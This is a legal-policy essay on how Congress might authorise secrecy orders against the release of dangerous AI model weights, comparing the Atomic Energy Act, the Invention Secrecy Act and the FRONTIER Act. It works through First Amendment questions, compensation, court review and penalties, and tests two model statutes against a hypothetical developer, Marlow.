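The June 2026 export letter took two closed models offline within hours but did not settle whether any existing law can stop a private company from publishing weights. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect a clear statement from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also worry that an agency's ordinary procedures may be too slow for AI.

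A drafter could borrow from the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act, which differ on almost every important point. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, differs from both. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the release of a dangerous AI model with an order that lapses unless renewed.

### What the law controls

The Atomic Energy Act controls information on a subject in any form, while the Invention Secrecy Act controls one invention and material information about it. An AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would classify research on how to build powerful models. Congress could instead control particular weights files, or any model with a certain measured capability.

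The argument for classifying research is that secret weights do little good if anyone can read how to train an equivalent model. Mark and Scher compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science and chips to fissile material. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) shows that research is very hard to police. The paper concerns an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, not a domestic secrecy law, but the practical difficulties are much the same. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

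Enforcement would be easier because a serious project eventually needs more chips, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It would also help that, by Scher's estimate, only tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. He guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

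Even so, the 28 enforcement methods he lists include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, AI review of all their code, sting operations and lie detectors. He also suggests permanent auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike a power plant, however, an idea can leave the site with a researcher.

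A law about weights needs much less surveillance because it can focus on their release. Its main weakness is that changing a few weights produces a different file. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by extending an order to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't need such a rule because it restricts the information itself, whichever document contains it.

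A law that controlled capabilities would cover biological weapons and hacking, which the nuclear definition misses, but it would have to specify how much help is too much. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The computing threshold is easy to check, but Marlow's model might fall below it and so not be covered at all. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods tend to make smaller models more capable.

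The most workable law would probably restrict specific weights files and their modified versions, and use capability to decide which files to restrict. Anyone who received an order would then know exactly what it covered.

### Whether weights are speech

Whether the law covers research or weights also affects whether courts would uphold it. Mark and Scher think that classifying research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Under the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and that a court might want hard evidence of it.

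Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. It probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in a form that other people can read, teach and criticise. But nobody discusses billions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, rather than source code, the version that a programmer writes.

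The comparison comes from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which an academic challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and an appeal court agreed in 1999. Mark and Scher read the appeal court's decision as declining to extend that protection to object code. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

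Later courts have mostly asked what the code does. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) also protected source code, but held that its functions matter when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) treated code as partly expression and partly a tool, and upheld a restriction on software that unlocked DVDs. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), an engineer was charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. He argued that code was speech, but the judge let the charge stand. *Alavi* is the closest of these to Marlow's situation, but it was a prosecution over an export, not an order to stop a publication.

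Marlow could reply that the government objects to what its model writes. Mark and Scher accept that a test for weapons information may count as regulation of content. If weights are speech, a court would then apply its strictest standard, which requires the government to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. They think the government could meet that standard, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. The case supports restrictions based on future harm. But the charity wanted to work directly with named groups, whereas Marlow would be publishing to everyone, and the Court stressed that the ban did not cover independent advocacy.

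Legal writers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, treats them mainly as instructions to a machine, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protection. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is closer to Rozenshtein's view. It points out that a model's answer may express an opinion that neither the user nor the developer holds, but doesn't claim that weights fall wholly outside the First Amendment.

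The comparison with object code is convincing for the file itself, but less so for the effect of a secrecy order, which would also keep people without the file from reading what the model would have written for them. The Supreme Court has long recognised the rights of listeners as well as speakers.

A drafter can include First Amendment safeguards without predicting who will win in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the question is open but argues that any system for licensing weights should include such safeguards. Mark and Scher likewise advise policymakers to assume a high level of First Amendment protection. This advice is sound because safeguards would slow the agency somewhat, while a court might reject a law without them in its first case, just as the government was trying to stop a release.

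### What makes the law apply

Restricted Data is secret from its creation, so a publisher can't lawfully release it before officials notice. This would be the main attraction of an automatic law for weights. The main defect is that a developer may not know what training has put into the weights. Someone who writes a paper on weapons design at least knows what it is about, but Marlow could come under a legal duty overnight, without warning, when a training run finished.

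A secrecy order avoids that problem because the owner's duty begins when the order arrives. But officials must first know that the invention exists. Inventors disclose their inventions to the patent office to get a patent, but AI developers have no such reason to show anyone their weights, so a law based on orders would also need to require developers to notify officials before releasing weights.

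Congress could instead make a test result the trigger, which neither secrecy law does. A published test would give developers fair warning, but someone other than the developer would have to be responsible for running it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the law by not testing. Passing a test also shouldn't permanently exempt a model, since the test could have missed a secret.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. That definition may not suit open weights. A country that used Marlow's model might need years to build a weapon, so Marlow could argue that nothing catastrophic is impending even though the release is only 21 days away. A better definition would measure urgency by how soon the release becomes irreversible.

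### Telling a developer about a secret rule

Both secrecy laws rely on criteria that officials keep partly secret, but under the patent law an inventor receives an order and can obey it. If a law made model weights secret automatically, a developer would have to follow rules it couldn't fully read, and would learn of a mistake only when officials accused it of one.

The simplest remedy is for officials to warn a company privately, but they can warn only companies they know about. They could also publish a deliberately vague list of sensitive subjects, though developers would then have to be cautious about many harmless models.

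A government laboratory could also test the weights in secret and tell the developer only whether they passed. Marlow would get a usable answer without learning the secret. But this could still leak information if a developer submitted many versions, each trained on slightly different text. Each pass or fail can distinguish two possibilities, so twenty carefully designed submissions could in principle distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million. The laboratory would have to limit the number of submissions and check that each was a model the developer planned to release.

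Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must do a technical assessment before making a full finding only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, and the assessment must apply those methods. This gives officials a reason not to publish any. The bill could avoid the problem by requiring an assessment every time.

It is more generous at the hearing, where the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, even if it is classified. That would be fair to Marlow but unworkable if the evidence were Restricted Data, because Marlow's staff have no clearances. Showing it only to lawyers with clearances, as in the *Progressive* case, would leave the lawyers without help from Marlow's engineers. A summary that the judge had checked against the original might work better.

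### Who decides, and for how long

The nuclear rules leave decisions on private information to the two most senior officials in the Department of Energy. The patent procedure involves two offices, but neither independently judges the whole question, because the defence agency doesn't have to consider what the public loses through secrecy and the Commissioner can't refuse the agency's request.

No single agency has expertise in every danger a general AI model might pose. NNSA can judge a model's answer about nuclear weapons and the NSA can judge a hacking tool, but neither has much reason to know about biological viruses. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule them. A stronger arrangement would require the agency with the relevant expertise to certify the danger, then let the Secretary decide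 whether it outweighs the value of the release. The agency and the Secretary would both need short deadlines, since a committee of agencies could easily use up Marlow's three weeks.

Restricted Data status has no expiry date, and agencies can keep renewing patent secrecy orders. An AI law should set firmer time limits on secrecy and, unlike the patent law, keep them in force during national emergencies.

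Weights probably need shorter orders than patents do. A year-long order could easily outlast its usefulness, since the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American one about six months older. A final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time only after a new finding based on current facts, so officials would have to justify a long-running order about four times a year. If a model's answer to a nuclear question was still dangerous and still unavailable elsewhere after five years, they could keep renewing the order.

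The bill also requires each order to state what would end it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so. The Secretary must answer within 14 days any request to lift an order, a protection that owners of secret patents lack.

### Paying for the delay

The Atomic Energy Act has no compensation scheme that clearly covers a weights file, and patent law compensates only owners who can prove actual damage. The FRONTIER Act has no compensation clause, so a developer under that bill would have to rely on the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

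Courts don't treat every loss from regulation as a taking. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court denied compensation to traders who could no longer sell objects made with eagle feathers, partly because they could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. By the same reasoning, Marlow would have a weak claim if an order stopped it from publishing the weights but let it sell access to the model. Its claim would be stronger if the order also required it to shut down its servers.

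Lost sales are a poor measure of harm to a company that planned to give its weights away. Congress could instead divide the documented cost of training by the number of days the model is likely to be useful, and pay that amount for each day of delay. If Marlow spent $20 million on a model with a useful life of one year, it would receive about $55,000 a day. The figure would be crude, and developers would have an incentive to inflate their costs. But an agency could calculate it within weeks, whereas owners of secret patents have waited years for a valuation.

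The government needn't pay compensation for every secrecy order. It can reasonably argue that nobody has a right to profit from publishing material that helps someone with a weapon. The case for payment is strongest when the order turns out to have been a mistake. Taking the money from the agency's own budget would also discourage it from ordering secrecy whenever it had the slightest doubt.

### Court review

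Only the Atomic Energy Act makes the government persuade a judge first. Patent secrecy orders and export letters take effect without one.

Mark and Scher think a licence to release a model would count as an administrative prior restraint, which courts tolerate more readily than a ban on publishing research. If weights are speech and the rule concerns their content, the licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. An injunction under the Atomic Energy Act does well on the last two, but its standards are unclear because the guides are secret. The Invention Secrecy Act does badly on all four.

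Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary bears the burden of showing adequate evidence, but may appoint the hearing officer. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

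Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the challenger claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Marlow could therefore wait more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. An argument that this particular order violated its freedom of speech might not fit the exception. The judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard easier for the government to meet than the one Judge Warren applied to *The Progressive*.

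If weights are speech, this delay is the bill's weakest point. Mark and Scher take part of their list from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system and held that the censor must go to court promptly. Congress could require the same here. The agency could stop a release on its own authority for a few days, but the order would lapse unless the agency asked a judge to confirm it. Since the government got its first order against *The Progressive* ten days after receiving the article, two weeks doesn't seem too short.

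### Information already public

The patent law treats published information more sensibly than the nuclear law does, because earlier publication can be a reason to lift an order.

The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that people can already get in "a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general AI model like Marlow's. The exclusion would protect a model that repeats a textbook, but it probably wouldn't protect the tester's page, because no publication puts the facts on that page together, even though each one is public.

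The exclusion also means that Marlow couldn't show the page was public by pointing to a downloadable rival model that produced the same page. This prevents one careless release from making every later one lawful. But an order against Marlow would achieve little if anyone who wanted the page could get it from the rival. A better rule would require officials to identify what extra help Marlow's weights would give someone who already had every other published model. They might still find some, for example if Marlow's model ran on much cheaper computers.

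A law for weights also has to deal with files already in circulation. An order could make the developer take down its own copy and could bind anyone who knowingly worked with the developer. But it couldn't sensibly make everyone who downloaded the file while that was lawful a criminal. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem by not making mere possession of Restricted Data an offence.

### Penalties

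The patent law's fine would mean little to a large AI company, although a prison term would matter to its staff. The Atomic Energy Act's penalties are much heavier, but prosecutors rarely use them. Mark and Scher explain that a trial could reveal more of the secret, and that officials often prefer to deal with leaks informally. Their example is Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

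Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking an order could cost up to $10 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. A wilful violation could also bring ten years in prison. Daily penalties work well against a closed model that a company refuses to switch off, but less well against an upload, which could do all its damage in an hour and cost the company no more than a single day's penalty. The bill's injunction power, which has no equivalent in the Invention Secrecy Act, matters more. If the Attorney General shows that someone is about to break an order, the court must issue an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

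Harsh penalties are easier to justify for breaking an order than for breaking an automatic law, because a developer that received an order knew what it had to do. An automatic law would tend to penalise careful testing, as the Atomic Energy Act does. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting any developer that promptly reported a worrying result and waited for an answer.

Employees are also likely to know about a planned release before officials do. Scher suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A share of a $10 million penalty would be a strong incentive, but whistleblowers would receive it only after a violation, so a law meant to prevent releases would also need to pay for early warnings.

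### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the patent law than to the nuclear one because it restricts nothing until an official issues an order, and officials must make a new decision to renew that order. Like the nuclear law, it applies to private work that nobody has submitted to the government and lets the Attorney General go to court before a violation. Unlike either law, it requires the Secretary to publish every final order, with sensitive parts removed, and to send every order to Congress within three days.

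The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another export letter on those grounds. It might also affect a suit under the Atomic Energy Act. The government could argue that it was protecting Restricted Data rather than acting on a catastrophic risk, but its evidence of harm would look much the same in both cases. The drafters could avoid this dispute by stating whether the Act still applies.

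An order could reach any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its income, but the bill's outside checks cover far fewer companies. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years need an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which must tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A smaller company like Marlow must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases it, but that may give officials no time to examine the weights.

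The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fill much of that gap. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, including classified tests, and ban developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part. Officials could demand the weights. The ban would not apply to a developer that took part, even if its model failed the tests, so the bill would give officials an early look at a model but no clear power to keep it secret. In that respect it complements the FRONTIER Act.

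Both bills will lapse if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. The 22 July text of the FRONTIER Act still has blanks for its number and committee.

### Marlow under two model statutes

A short statute on the nuclear pattern might read:

1. Weights are protected from the moment training produces them if they give users substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction beyond what public sources give.
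2. Nobody may give protected weights to a person whom the agency has not authorised.
3. A developer may ask the agency whether weights are protected, and the agency must answer within 60 days.
4. Protection ends only when the agency releases the weights in writing.
5. Anyone who breaks clause 2 with reason to believe that the weights are protected faces up to ten years in prison.

A statute based on renewable orders might read:

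1. A developer must give the agency its weights and test results at least 14 days before publishing the weights.
2. Within those 14 days, the agency may forbid publication if it finds in writing that the weights give users substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction beyond what public sources give.
3. The agency must ask a court to confirm the order within 14 days of serving it. The court must decide within another 14 days, and the agency must prove its case.
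4. A confirmed order lasts 90 days. The agency may renew it with a new finding and the court's approval.
5. If the court refuses to confirm the order, the agency must pay the developer 1/365 of its documented training cost for each day of delay.
6. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

Suppose Marlow contacts the agency on day 1, as soon as the tester reports the possible nuclear answer, and the agency takes the report seriously. Under the order statute, the agency serves an order on day 12.

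| Day | Automatic statute | Order statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before day 1 | The weights may already be protected, though nobody knows it | Marlow has no duty yet |
| 1 | Marlow asks whether the weights are protected | Marlow hands over the weights and test results |
| 12 | Marlow waits | The agency forbids publication |
| 21 | Marlow misses its planned release | Marlow misses its planned release |
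| 26 | Marlow waits | Last day for the agency to go to court |
| 40 | Marlow waits | Last day for the court to decide |
| 61 | Last day for the agency to answer | The order continues if the court confirmed it |
| 130 | Any protection continues | A confirmed order ends unless the agency renews it |

If the tester was wrong and the model gives no dangerous help, the automatic statute could delay Marlow by 40 days without compensation. If the agency wrongly decided that the weights were protected, the delay could last indefinitely, because the statute provides no appeal. Under the order statute, the delay would last 19 days if a court refused to confirm the order on day 40. With training costs of $20 million, the agency would owe Marlow about $1.04 million.

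If the tester was right but the agency's experts found nothing, the result would be equally bad under both laws. The agency would clear the weights in writing or let the 14 days pass, and Marlow, having complied with the law, could publish them. The victims of a later attack would suffer for the agency's mistake.

The statutes differ more if no tester raises the problem. The automatic statute would still protect the weights, but Marlow wouldn't know to ask about them. It would publish on day 21, and its staff would probably have committed no crime, because they had no reason to suspect anything. Under the order statute, Marlow would have to submit the weights anyway, and the agency would have two weeks to find the nuclear answer itself. That is very little time to test a large model, so Congress might want a longer notice period, though every extra day would delay harmless releases.

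An employee who leaked the weights on day 17 could face prison under either law. The automatic statute would also cover strangers who passed on copies after reading about the danger, while the order statute would cover only people who knew of the order, and neither law would get the copies back. Under the automatic statute, Marlow may also have broken the law by sharing last year's weights with the forty researchers who now have them, if those weights can produce the same page. Its defence would be that it had no reason to suspect they could when it shared them.

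The agency might also be too short of staff to reach a decision. Marlow would then still be waiting on day 61 under the automatic statute, unsure whether publishing was a crime. Under the order statute, it could publish on day 21 as planned, even if the agency had not reviewed the file.
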